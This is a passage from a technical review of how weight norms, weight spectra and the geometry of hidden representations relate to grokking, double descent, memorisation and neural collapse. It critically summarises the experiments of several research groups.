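Double descent is a second reason to expect large weights where generalization is poor. The hand-built network from the beginning can show this if the number of hidden units varies. The training inputs are again 1, 2 and 3, with the correct answers 1, 2 and 3. In each row, the output weights are the smallest ones that make the training loss as low as possible:

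| Thresholds of the hidden units | Norm of the output weights | Answer for the input 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.40 |
| 0.5, 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.81 |
| 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.00 |
| 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 2.2 | 4.03 |

The right answer is 4, so the test error falls, rises and falls again. Both the error and the norm peak at three units, where only one exact fit exists. With five units there are many exact fits, and the one with the smallest norm is more accurate. Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal plotted the same peak in the norm for a model with fixed random features on MNIST. The norms in the toy autoencoder also peaked at an intermediate dataset size.

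The table also shows that the norm is a limited measure of generalization, since the network with one unit has the smallest norm but gives a worse answer than the network with five. A small norm can mean that a model has found a simple fit among many, or just that the model is too small to fit the data.

### One function at many norms

Rescaling the hand-built network changed its norm but not its function. This is possible in any ReLU network, because max(10z, 0) = 10 max(z, 0). If two layers each have a norm of 1, multiplying the first layer's weights and thresholds by 10 and dividing the second layer's weights by 10 raises the total norm from 1.4 to 10 without changing any output.

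Weight decay limits this freedom. Suppose a unit's incoming weights have norm a and its outgoing weights have norm b. After rescaling by a factor c, their squared norms add up to

c²a² + b²/c²,

which is smallest, at 2ab, when c² = b/a. Training with weight decay pushes each unit towards this balance, where its incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. In the hand-built network with thresholds 0, 1.5 and 2.5, balancing every unit gives a total norm of 1.4 for the ordered answers and 11.3 for the shuffled ones. The argument that rules are cheaper therefore survives, since it compares the smallest weights for each function. But someone who computes the norm of a finished network can't assume that training balanced it, especially if there was no weight decay.

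In classification, we can also increase the norm by multiplying only the output layer by 10. All the scores grow by the same factor, so the predicted class stays the same. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the scores keeps lowering cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Without weight decay, the norm can therefore keep rising whether the network has memorized or generalized.

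Normalization layers weaken the link further. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a hidden vector and divides by its standard deviation. If the weights just before it grow tenfold, the division removes the factor of 10, so the network's output stays the same without changes to other layers. The size of those weights still affects training. Weights that are 10 times larger get a gradient that is 10 times smaller, so a step of plain gradient descent changes their direction only a hundredth as much. Weight decay works partly by keeping these weights small enough for gradient steps to keep changing their direction.

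### Generalizing with a rising norm

The clearest counterexample comes from Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay, and the network grokked while its weight norm rose.

This result is a little less convincing because 90% of the table was training data, so a network that had only learned to ignore the order of the two numbers could already answer most of the missing pairs. The second task doesn't have this problem. Its target is half the square of a weighted sum of random inputs, and a network without weight decay again grokked as its weight norm rose.

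One explanation of grokking is that the network changes how it learns during training. If small changes in the weights are enough to fit the training set, the hidden units respond almost as they did at random initialization, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. This is called lazy training. In rich training, the hidden units change and the network learns new features. In this explanation, grokking occurs when a network first fits its training data lazily, with features that don't suit the task, and learns better features later.

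In the squared-sum task, the units respond almost linearly at first, so the network initially fits the data with linear functions. These are useless for predicting a square, and test loss rises. It falls when the units align with the direction that the target depends on. With D inputs, generalizing takes on the order of D² examples if the features are fixed and on the order of D if they are learned, so grokking should occur between these sizes. In one set of runs, a network trained on 50 examples never generalized, one trained on 120 grokked, and one trained on 500 generalized without a delay.

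This account also explains the results of *Omnigrok*. Large initial weights make a network lazy, and so does scaling up its output. For a two-layer network, Kumar and colleagues found that doubling the initial weights had about the same effect as multiplying the output by four. They also eliminated grokking on MNIST by changing only the output scale, keeping the initial weight norm the same. The large weights therefore delayed generalization by making the network lazy.

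This theory also accounts for weight decay, which ends lazy training by forcing the hidden units to change. In a transformer trained on modular addition, raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and a larger output scale brought it back. The theory and the norm account predict the same inverse relation between weight decay and delay, so finding that relation doesn't favor either one. However, the same transformer stops behaving like a linear model early in training and still groks, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that the lazy-to-rich transition is sufficient for grokking but not necessary.

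The experiments show that grokking needs neither weight decay nor a falling norm. They are weaker evidence against the idea of circuit efficiency, which concerns training with weight decay. Without weight decay, there is no particular reason to expect training to favor the solution with the smaller norm.

Tasks where the smallest weights don't generalize challenge this idea more directly. Suppose a linear model's true weights are (1, 0) and the only training example is the input (2, 1) with the output 2. The weights with the smallest Euclidean norm that fit this example are (0.8, 0.4), with a norm of 0.89 compared with 1 for the true weights. For the input (0, 1), they give 0.4 instead of the correct 0. Minimizing the sum of the absolute weights, known as the ℓ1 norm, gives (1, 0) because this penalty favours solutions with many zeros.

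Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, studied this case on a larger scale. They tried to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With a small ℓ1 penalty, gradient descent first fitted the measurements and much later recovered the list. With ordinary weight decay and large initial weights, the error dropped suddenly as the norm fell, as in grokking, but the model never recovered the list. They prove that, with fewer measurements than unknowns, the solution weight decay favours generally can't be the true one.

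They also trained an MLP on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, replacing weight decay with either an ℓ1 penalty or a penalty on the singular values, which favours low-rank weight matrices. Both led to grokking, and with the ℓ1 penalty the ℓ2 norm rose while the network generalized. The delay before generalization was again roughly inversely proportional to the penalty's strength. Weight decay is one of several penalties that can favour a general solution, and which of them works depends on the structure of the task.

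Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, also report generalization with a rising norm and no weight decay, and say that this refutes the norm account. Their evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the networks were students that learned addition or subtraction modulo 107 partly from the output probabilities of a teacher, a network that had already grokked the same operation modulo 113. Without a teacher, a network trained on 30% of the table grokked within 15,000 steps with weight decay but not without it. The experiment shows that a network can generalize while its norm rises if another network supplies information about the rule, but not that the student would have found the rule alone.

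The norm can also fall as expected and still be uninformative about generalization. *Deep Grokking* (Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi, 2024) trained MLPs with 4, 8 and 12 layers on MNIST, with initial weights eight times the usual size and a small weight decay, and compared two training set sizes at each depth. The networks generalized at different times, and with 7,000 images the deeper ones improved in two separate jumps. But the norm curves for the two training sets largely overlapped, and they fell smoothly through both jumps.

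*Omnigrok*'s account could still hold if the critical norm depends on the amount of data, so that the same curve crosses it at different times. But the norm would then be informative only to someone who already knew the critical value. Fan and colleagues suggest the rank of the hidden vectors as a better indicator, since it did change at the jumps. But in the 12-layer network trained on 7,000 images, rank rose during the first improvement and fell during the second.

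### Holding the norm in place

In June 2026, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tried to reconcile these results by controlling the norm directly. (The first author also led the studies of spectral entropy and effective rank.)

They first trained a two-layer MLP on modular addition in the usual way, with weight decay. For modulus 59, the weight norm at grokking was between 54.8 and 56.4, whether the training set covered 30% or 65% of the addition table. This norm varied by 1–2% for a given modulus and weight decay. At a higher weight decay, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the time to grokking sevenfold but the norm at grokking by less than 1%. This consistency looks like strong evidence for a critical norm.

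To test this, they repeated the training but clamped the norm. Once the network had memorized the training set, they rescaled all its weights after every step to keep the total norm at a chosen value. The table shows the median number of steps until test accuracy reached 90%:

| Norm, relative to its natural value at grokking | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
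| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The network grokked at every one of these norms, so grokking did not require the apparent critical value. But a higher norm made grokking much slower. Between 0.85 and 1.25 times the natural value, the time to grok grew exponentially, roughly doubling with every 10% increase in the norm. Above that, it grew more slowly. At 1.30 times the natural value and the lower learning rate, no run grokked in the first 20,000 steps, so a shorter experiment would have suggested that a high norm prevents grokking. Truong and colleagues had drawn that conclusion in an earlier report.

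The rescaling itself did not cause the delay, because clamping the norm at its natural value produced almost none. Changing the norm once and then releasing it also had little effect, since training soon brought it back. In the table, a 53% increase in the norm, from the first row to the last, multiplied the time by 19 at the lower learning rate, while an eightfold change in the learning rate altered it by a factor of between 1.7 and 3.2. This counts against the idea that the norm matters only because larger weights make each step relatively smaller, since the change in learning rate should then have had a much larger effect than the change in norm.

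Both sides were partly right if the critical norm is just the value that ordinary training happens to reach when the general solution takes over. Runs with the same weight decay grok at similar norms, and runs under other conditions can grok at higher or lower ones. The norm can't serve as a signature of generalization on its own, because a network with a clamped norm has the same norm when it has only memorized the training set as it does thousands of steps later, when it generalizes.

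The clamping experiment rules out, in this setting, a fixed norm that the network must reach before it can generalize. It doesn't rule out circuit efficiency, because a network whose total norm is fixed can still lower its loss by shifting more of that norm to the more efficient circuit.

In the group's earlier runs, a weight decay of 0.3 led to grokking at a norm of about 63. This doesn't fit the group's further claim that no weight decay can reach the slow states at norms of 63 to 71, and that the delay there must therefore come from the norm itself. The group based this claim on a comparison that used only weight decays of 1 and above.

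The effect depends on the architecture and the task:

- In a one-layer transformer with LayerNorm, the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% between training sets of different sizes. The norm of the output weights, which come after the last normalization, varied by only 3–5%. Clamping any one group of weights changed the time to grokking by a factor of about two at most.
- In the same transformer without LayerNorm, the exponential delay returned and was steeper. Holding the norm 15% above its natural value raised the median from about 6,600 steps to 74,000.
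- For modulus 31, a network held at 0.85 times the natural norm did not grok in the available time, so there may be a minimum norm for small tasks.
- On sparse parity, where the answer depends on a few bits out of many, the norm at grokking changed with the amount of data. High norms behaved just like weaker weight decay there.

All of these results come from one small group, which used small networks and artificial tasks and has no theory that predicts the rate of the exponential. However, the clamping experiment is easy to repeat, and its effect on the time to grokking is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

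Manir and Rupa had reported a critical norm three months earlier, based on less evidence. They measured the root-mean-square weight, which is the norm divided by the square root of the number of weights, in one run of each of six networks. In the five networks of width 512, it averaged 0.0219 at grokking, with a standard deviation of 14.5% of the mean. The sixth network, which was half as wide and had fewer layers, grokked at 0.0695.

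They interpret this as a threshold that depends on width but not on architecture. However, the average includes two transformers that grokked at very different values, 0.0254 with a weight decay of 1 and 0.0160 with a weight decay of 5. This agrees with Truong and colleagues' finding that weight decay sets the norm at grokking. The agreement between architectures also depends partly on the measure used. The transformers have nearly three times as many weights as the MLPs, so at similar root-mean-square values their total norms are much larger.

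The study's most striking comparison, between an MLP with ReLU units and one with GELU units, a smoother alternative, has a similar problem, because the GELU network also had twice the weight decay. The two networks grokked at almost the same norm, but the ReLU network took 6.9 times as long. Manir and Rupa conclude that the type of unit determines how fast a network groks, but not the norm at which it does. A GELU network with the same weight decay as the ReLU network grokked at a slightly higher norm, and the ReLU network took only 3.3 times as long.

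### The spectrum of the weights

The norm combines all the weights into one number, so it can't show how they are distributed. An alternative is the spectrum of a weight matrix W, the list of eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, where N is one of the dimensions of the matrix. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the matrix acts along one direction. If the weights are random and independent, nearly all the eigenvalues of a large matrix fall between two limits that depend only on its shape and the variance of its weights. Eigenvalues above the upper limit usually reflect something the network has learned.

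In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) used the spectrum to study training that continues long after grokking. They trained a three-layer MLP on 1,000 MNIST images for ten million steps, with large initial weights and no weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this collapse anti-grokking. In a transformer trained on modular addition, average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%. Both accuracies remained above chance, which is 10% for MNIST and about 1% for addition modulo 113, although the paper describes the collapse as a return to chance.

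In the MNIST network, the weight norm rose throughout training, as the network memorized, came to generalize and then lost that ability. Neither the norm's value nor the direction of its change therefore marked the collapse in generalization. A small weight decay kept the norm down and nearly prevented the collapse, which is consistent with the view that weight decay protects generalization, even though the norm itself was a poor indicator of it.

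Prakash and Martin's main alternative is to count what they call correlation traps. To find them, they shuffle all the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement, and check whether some eigenvalue still lies far above the random limit. This can happen when a few weights are enormous. In the first layer of the MNIST network, the largest weight after the collapse was about −14.8, roughly 50 times the largest possible starting value. If the other weights kept about their initial spread, this one weight would produce an eigenvalue more than four times the random limit, wherever the shuffling put it. But it would raise the layer's norm by only 2.5%, so such a change can be hard to detect from the norm.

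The first two layers of the network had no traps before or during grokking. After the collapse, the first layer had 7.5 traps on average and the second had one. The strongest direction in the first layer also changed from a smooth ring to a shape resembling the digit 8, which Prakash and Martin interpret as a memorized prototype. With weight decay, the first layer still developed two traps and the second developed one, but test accuracy fell only slightly. A trap is therefore not enough to show that a network has stopped generalizing.

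Prakash and Martin's second measure is the exponent α, which describes how quickly the number of eigenvalues falls off towards large values. According to the theory behind it, layers generalize best when α is close to 2 and overfit when it is below 2. In the MNIST network, the average over two layers was 4.0 before grokking, 2.9 near the peak and 1.1 after the collapse. This is the predicted order, but 2.9 is not very close to 2. In the modular-addition network, α rose instead of falling after the collapse. Prakash and Martin attribute this to a different kind of failure, in which the network forgets its rule. With that explanation, values on either side of 2 count as support for the theory, which makes the theory harder to test.

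Martin wrote WeightWatcher, the software that computes both measures, and co-wrote the theories behind its thresholds. The paper compares these measures with the norm and three others and finds that only its own succeed. Martin's involvement doesn't make the result wrong, but an independent test would be more convincing, and the software is open for others to use. Such a test could also measure how common the collapse is. Both experiments ran far longer than usual, and the MNIST network used AdamW, which divides each gradient by its recent size and so can keep taking large steps when the loss is almost zero. That might be how a few weights grew so large.

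Prakash and Martin also found correlation traps and many layers with α below 2 in two OpenAI language models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They suggest that these anomalies may harm the models in unpredictable ways, but they did not measure any harm. They also did not test causation in the small networks, for example by shrinking the few enormous weights to see whether test accuracy recovers.

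## The shape of class clouds

The norm and the spectrum describe a network's weights without reference to any input. To classify inputs, a network has to bring examples of the same class together and keep different classes apart, and its hidden vectors show how well it does this. A class cloud, which many papers call a manifold, is the set of hidden vectors a network produces at a given layer for all inputs of one class. Golwala's distance ratio compares these clouds by their spread and the distances between their centres, but other measures describe their shape in more detail.

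Each class has a training cloud, the hidden vectors of its training examples, and a population cloud, the hidden vectors of every input of that class that the data source could produce. Researchers estimate the population cloud from held-out examples. Training acts directly only on the training cloud, so a network could shrink that cloud to a point and leave the population cloud as large as before.

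### Radius, dimension and critical dimension

The radius of a cloud is how far its points lie from its centre, relative to the centre's distance from the origin. Its dimension is roughly the number of directions in which it spreads. Both affect how easily the output layer can separate classes, because that layer can only use flat boundaries in the space of hidden vectors.

The critical dimension, N_crit, measures this separability. We project all the hidden vectors onto a random n-dimensional subspace and check whether a flat boundary through the origin still separates the clouds. N_crit is the smallest n for which it does with a probability of at least one half. If N_crit is low, the classes stay separable even after we discard most of the dimensions.

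Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, use cloud shape to predict how well image classifiers transfer to new classes. They express the critical dimension as

N_crit = P·D / (Ψ(1 + R⁻²)).

Here P is the number of clouds, D is their effective dimension and R is their effective radius. "Effective" means that D and R give most weight to the points that limit where a boundary can go. The utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has compressed the clouds more than is needed to separate them.

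For MobileNetV3-Large, an image classifier, the team measured a D of 13.07 and a Ψ of 0.956. Suppose that R is 1 and that we compare two classes. Then

N_crit = 2 × 13.07 / (0.956 × 2) = 13.7.

Halving the dimension would reduce this to 6.8, and halving the radius would reduce it to 5.5, if nothing else changed. But Ψ goes to zero along with the radius R. If Ψ stayed fixed, the formula would give an N_crit of zero at zero radius, yet two classes that have shrunk to single points at right angles to each other still have an N_crit of 1, because projecting them onto a random line puts them on opposite sides of the origin half the time.

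N_crit is highest when the hidden vectors are unrelated to the classes. Thomas Cover showed that if we split 2n points at random into two groups, a boundary through the origin separates the groups in n dimensions half of the time. N_crit is therefore about 30 for two clouds of 30 unrelated points each, and about 50 for two clouds of 50. Values are only comparable if they were computed with the same number of points per cloud.

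Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, use a two-dimensional example to explain why random projections are informative. (Chi-Ning Chou is first author of both papers.) Suppose that two classes have their centres 2 units to the left and right of the origin, and that both spread by 1 unit along the line through the centres. Their spread across that line varies. A classifier then sees the points along only one direction:

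| Shape of both clouds | Spread across the line | Accuracy along the best direction | Accuracy 60 degrees away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | 0.1 | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| Circle | 1 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| Pancake | 10 | 97.7% | 54.6% |

The best possible accuracy is the same for all three shapes, but needles are the only shape for which nearly any direction classifies well. An output layer trained on limited data is unlikely to find the best direction exactly, so needles should generalize better. N_crit rises from needles to pancakes.

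### Memorized labels in the deep layers

In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) used an earlier version of these measures to find where in a network memorization happens. They shuffled a fraction of the labels in the training data (half, for example) and trained image classifiers on it without weight decay. Their main example is VGG-16, a deep convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

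The images with shuffled labels were grouped in two ways, by the label used in training and by the true label. Both groupings use the same hidden vectors but divide them into different clouds. If the clouds for the shuffled labels are easy to separate, the network has memorized those labels. If the clouds for the true labels are easy to separate, the network has represented what the images show.

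At peak test accuracy, the training images with shuffled labels, grouped by their true labels, formed clouds that looked like those of test images at every layer. Grouped by their shuffled labels, the same images were barely more separable than random groups. The network classified many of them correctly, although it was being trained to give the wrong answer.

By the end of training, the network had fitted the shuffled labels. The shuffled-label clouds had shrunk in radius and dimension, but only in the last few layers, where the change was abrupt. In those layers, the true-label clouds had become harder to separate. The early layers still grouped the images mostly by what they showed.

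The team then reset only one layer's weights to their values from earlier in training. Resetting the last convolutional layer recovered more than 90% of the network's best test accuracy, even though three layers came after it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the memorization depends on the weights of late layers. It doesn't show that the shape of the clouds causes the memorization, since resetting a layer changes much more than the clouds' shape.

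Stephenson and colleagues also explain why the network ignores wrong labels at first. Early in training, it gives all classes about the same probability. The output weights for a class then move in the direction of the average hidden vector of the examples with that label, minus the average of all examples. Correctly labelled images of one class have features in common, so their average differs from the overall average. Images that share a random label are a random sample of the whole dataset, so their average is close to the overall average and they have almost no effect on the weights. By the last phase of training, correctly and randomly labelled images contribute about equally to the gradient.

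Cloud dimension also followed double descent. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 with 10% label noise, the dimension of the test clouds fell, rose and fell again as the networks got wider, while radius and the correlation between class centres each changed in only one direction. Stephenson and colleagues do not settle the cause, but the result suggests that, in this setting, the dimension of the population clouds is a better indicator than their radius.

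### Neural collapse

The training clouds of a classifier often keep shrinking long after it has fitted its training set. Papyan, Han and Donoho described the end point of this process in 2020 and named it neural collapse. It has four parts:

- The hidden vectors of each class, in the layer before the output, converge to a single point.
- The class centres, measured from their common mean, become equally long and equally far apart. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1), which gives 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.
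- The output weights for each class point in the same direction as its centre.
- The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest centre.

*Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier result by Zhu and colleagues that training clouds collapse even when all the labels are random. A network that has only memorized can therefore have perfectly collapsed clouds, with the lowest possible radius and a low N_crit, even though it appears to have discarded everything about its training examples except their class. Any signature that relies on the tightness of training clouds can't distinguish such a network from one that generalizes.

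This is unsurprising under the usual theory of neural collapse, which assumes the network is powerful enough to give every training example any hidden vector, and so treats the hidden vectors as free variables. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in a version where activations can't be negative and the penalties on large weights and activations are weak enough, every optimal solution is collapsed. The images don't appear in this problem, so whether their labels are true or random doesn't affect the optimum.

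Memorization does affect the population cloud. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with nine hidden layers on pairs of classes from four image datasets, and gave 2.5% to 40% of the training examples a random label. They measured memorization as the total distance of these examples from the centre of their true class's test cloud, and dilation as the spread of the test clouds relative to the distance between them. The square root of dilation increased roughly in proportion to memorization, as long as memorization was not too large.

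Their explanation is that a mislabelled image resembles others of its true class, so the network has to separate inputs it would otherwise treat alike, which also scatters new images of that class. With two classes and their smoothing setting, label smoothing trains the network towards probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. It reduced memorization and usually improved test accuracy, but the relation between memorization and dilation was the same as without smoothing.

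Two other loss functions gave a different relation. The difference may be partly due to the choice of measures, because doubling all the hidden vectors would double the memorization score but leave dilation unchanged.

### The case that collapse belongs to optimization

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) argues that much of the confusion about neural collapse comes from not specifying which clouds collapse. It distinguishes collapse of the training clouds from two kinds of test collapse. In weak test collapse, every new input maps to one of a few points, possibly the wrong one. In strong test collapse, each one maps to the point for its most probable class.

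The strong and weak forms of test collapse both require it to happen for a training set of any size, provided training continues long enough. The strong form is impossible in practice, because a network trained on ten images would have to classify new images as well as any classifier could. The weak form is possible but uninformative, because we can add layers to any classifier that turn its decision into a vector with a 1 for the chosen class and 0s for the others. The hidden vectors in the new last layer are then fully collapsed for all inputs, but the classifier's accuracy doesn't change.

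The same construction shows that collapse isn't sufficient for generalization, since it also produces collapse in a classifier that guesses at random. Collapse isn't necessary in principle either, because two networks can give the same answers even if only one of them has collapsed.

In experiments on five image datasets with several architectures, Hui and colleagues found that training clouds usually shrank to almost nothing and test clouds did not. When they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the test clouds became tighter, but the training clouds were looser at the end of training. They acknowledge that this loosening might disappear with longer training.

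Collapse can also discard information that a later task needs. Suppose a network learns only to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five, and its clouds collapse to two points for all inputs. A classifier given only these points can identify at most two of the ten kinds, so its accuracy can't exceed 20%. In a similar experiment, a network learned to tell animals from vehicles and was then trained further on the eight individual classes. Accuracy was lower when the training clouds were more collapsed at the start of this further training. However, the more and less collapsed networks came from different stages of one training run, so other effects of longer training could have contributed.

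Hui and colleagues conclude that neural collapse concerns optimization, meaning how training fits its examples, and not generalization. The result with random labels strongly supports this for training clouds. For population clouds, their evidence against a link to generalization is weaker than their conclusion suggests. The test clouds did get tighter as the networks generalized better, and they failed only the strict requirement of shrinking to points. Hui and colleagues argue that any network with a lower test error should show some tightening.

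### Shrinking population clouds and grokking

In *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, Sakamoto and Sato (2025) base their explanation of grokking on the spread of the population cloud. They first divide all hidden vectors by the length of the longest one, so that rescaling has no effect. They then measure the spread by the within-class variance v, which is the mean squared distance of a class's hidden vectors from their centre, over the whole population.

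Suppose there are two classes, and the centre of each lies at a distance m on the correct side of the decision boundary. The error rate on new inputs is then at most

1 / (1 + m²/v).

For m = 0.3, a variance of 0.09 allows an error rate of up to 50%, a variance of 0.01 allows up to 10%, and a variance of 0.001 allows up to 1.1%. The variance is enough for this argument because few points in a tight cloud can lie far from its centre. If the centre is on the wrong side of the decision boundary, the bound is useless however tight the cloud is.

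Training directly reduces only the variance of the training clouds, so Sakamoto and Sato need to link it to the population variance. They prove a bound on the difference between the two variances. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples in the class, and grows with the size of the weights.

This step is the weakest for the networks in question. The main experiment has about 100 images per class. Even if we set every unspecified constant to 1 and the factor for the weights to its smallest possible value, the bound on the difference is about 1.2. The rescaled variance can never exceed 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out fully collapsed training clouds alongside widely spread population clouds. It can't rule out this combination in general either, because training on random labels produces it.

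On this account, the delay in grokking is the time between fitting the training examples and the collapse of their clouds. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, fitting takes on the order of 1/η steps and collapse on the order of 1/(λη), so with a weight decay of 0.01, collapse would take roughly 100 times as long. The proof requires a first layer with about as many units as there are training examples. The norm account and the lazy-to-rich account predict the same dependence on weight decay.

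Sakamoto and Sato trained a four-layer MLP on 1,000 MNIST images, with initial weights eight times the usual size. The variance of the training clouds fell as test accuracy rose, and both happened earlier with stronger weight decay. In plots of individual pairs of digits, the clouds of held-out images were wide and crossed the decision boundary when the network had just fitted its training set. After 100,000 steps they were narrower, and test accuracy was 88%.

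The results were less clear for other architectures. A convolutional network didn't grok, but its clouds tightened as its accuracy rose. In a small transformer trained on MNIST, test accuracy tracked the older measure rather than the rescaled variance. The older measure divides the spread by the distance between centres. A network can have small clouds and still confuse the classes if they have not yet moved apart.

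Sakamoto and Sato leave out modular addition, so the explanation remains untested on the task where grokking is best understood. They reason that the task is closer to regression because its answers are ordered numbers. This is doubtful, since the networks in the standard experiments receive and produce the numbers as separate symbols.

### Separating the encoder from the readout

*Two Speeds of Learning* does cover modular addition. Chou and colleagues divide a network into an encoder φ, which produces the last hidden vector, and a readout W, the output layer that turns it into scores:

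f(x) = Wφ(x).

A network may then perform poorly on test data because its encoder fails to group new inputs by class, or because its readout uses directions that suit only the training examples, even though the encoder groups new inputs well.

To tell the two apart, the team froze the encoder, trained a new linear readout (a linear probe) on the same training examples with strong weight decay, and compared its accuracy with the original readout's. If the probe does much better on test data, the encoder has useful structure that the original readout doesn't use.

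They also measured how well the hidden vectors align with the labels. Alignment is high when examples of the same class have larger dot products with each other than with examples of other classes. In an idealized case, alignment is proportional to how fast a new readout, starting from zero, would begin to reduce the loss.

The grokking experiments covered addition modulo 113, the composition of permutations of five objects, and sparse parity, each with an MLP and a transformer. For addition, the dataset contained each pair of numbers in only one order, so a network couldn't answer test questions just by ignoring the order. The team computed N_crit for pairs of classes, using 30 points from each class.

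N_crit fell gradually throughout training. Depending on the task and architecture, about 20% to 80% of the total fall on training data, and about 5% to 50% on test data, came before test accuracy started to rise. This conflicts with a strict reading of the lazy-to-rich account, which implies that networks learn no useful features before grokking. If that were true, N_crit should stay level and then drop suddenly.

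The test data matter most here. Training clouds also become more separable when a network memorizes shuffled labels, so a fall in their N_crit is weak evidence of generalization. A fall on test data means that the encoder is starting to group inputs it was not trained on. At 50%, this is clear hidden progress, but at 5% nearly all of the change comes during or after grokking. The starting point is also slightly late, because it is set where test accuracy reaches 5% of its eventual maximum, which for addition is several times chance.

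The second main result is that alignment was much higher on training data than on test data before grokking. The gap was largest about when the network had fitted its training set, and it faded as the network generalized. The gap was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking. Most of these runs also had more training data, but the transformer on modular addition had the same amount in both cases.

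Chou and colleagues compute alignment from the hidden vectors and labels alone, without the readout's weights, so the gap directly shows that the encoder arranges training examples by class better than new ones. The encoder is therefore at least partly responsible for memorization, which fits Stephenson and colleagues' finding that memorization changes the hidden vectors of late layers. Chou and colleagues instead interpret the gap as the result of a readout that learns quickly and favours the training examples while the encoder improves slowly.

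### Opposite changes in MLPs and transformers

The formula for N_crit uses only the clouds' size, dimension and utility, but their directions relative to each other also matter. Centre alignment is high when the centres of different classes lie in similar directions from the origin, and axis alignment is high when different clouds spread along the same directions.

As the networks learned the grokking tasks, the radius and dimension of the clouds fell in both architectures. The alignments changed in opposite ways:

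| | Centre alignment | Axis alignment |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs | Rises | Falls |
| Transformers | Falls | Rises |

Higher centre alignment makes classes harder to separate. The effect of axis alignment is less certain, because *Two Speeds of Learning* describes higher axis alignment as helpful in one passage and harmful in another. A simple case supports the view that it helps. If two clouds each spread along one line, a readout has to ignore only one direction when the lines are parallel, but two when they are not.

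If this holds generally, both changes in transformers help separate the classes, and both changes in MLPs make separation harder. The improvement in MLPs must then come from their smaller radius and dimension. Both architectures eventually generalize, so neither direction of change can be a signature of generalization. Chou and colleagues suggest using the direction of change instead as evidence that two networks solve the same task by different methods. The clock and pizza networks would be a good test because their algorithms are already known.

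### Four warning signs

Researchers often produce grokking and double descent with unusual training recipes. Chou and colleagues propose four signs that such a recipe is interfering with learning:

| Warning sign | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| Readout overfitting | The gap between training and test accuracy is much larger for the network than for the probe |
| Degrading representation | The probe's accuracy falls while N_crit rises |
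| Suboptimal readout | The probe is much more accurate than the network |
| Spurious alignment | The hidden vectors align much better with a misleading signal, such as wrong labels, than with the true one |

None of the signs has a numerical threshold, so deciding whether a gap counts as "much larger" requires judgement. The fourth sign also depends on knowing what the misleading signal is.

The first test case was the MNIST grokking example from *Omnigrok*. The network was a three-layer MLP trained on 1,000 images, with initial weights six times the usual size. Its test accuracy eventually reached about 80%, but the first two signs appeared before it rose. The network's gap between training and test accuracy was much larger than the probe's. The probe also became less accurate while N_crit increased, so the early part of training was making the encoder worse.

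With ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images, both the grokking and the warning signs disappeared. Chou and colleagues conclude that the delayed generalization is an artifact of the training setup. Test accuracy does rise late in training, but they attribute this largely to the network recovering from a bad start rather than discovering a rule. They changed the initial weights and the amount of data together, so the comparison doesn't show which change was responsible.

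They also note that a support vector machine can reach almost 98% accuracy on MNIST. That is probably not a fair comparison, because 98% is typical of training on all 60,000 images.

This result weakens the evidence for Sakamoto and Sato's explanation. Their grokking runs used nearly the same training setup, with 1,000 images and initial weights eight times the usual size, on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images. Shrinking population clouds may well explain why test accuracy rises in those networks, but they may show grokking only because the large initial weights had spread the clouds out. Their four-layer network also had a different weight decay, so someone would have to measure N_crit and probe accuracy in it to be sure.

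The second case was double descent over training time, in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with up to 20% of the labels wrong. The last three signs appeared here. The probe was more accurate than the network on correct labels, for both training and test images. While test accuracy was falling, N_crit rose and alignment with the correct labels fell. The probe's accuracy only levelled off in this period, so the second sign was weaker than its definition requires. Later, the hidden vectors of the training images became better aligned with the noisy labels than with the correct ones.

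Without label noise, test accuracy didn't dip and the signs were absent, so double descent in this setup comes from the wrong labels. The analysis explains the dip better than the recovery. Test accuracy rose again while the wrong labels had their strongest influence on the hidden vectors, although one would expect that influence to lower it. The result also doesn't apply to double descent in general, since the toy autoencoder and linear regression both show it without label noise.

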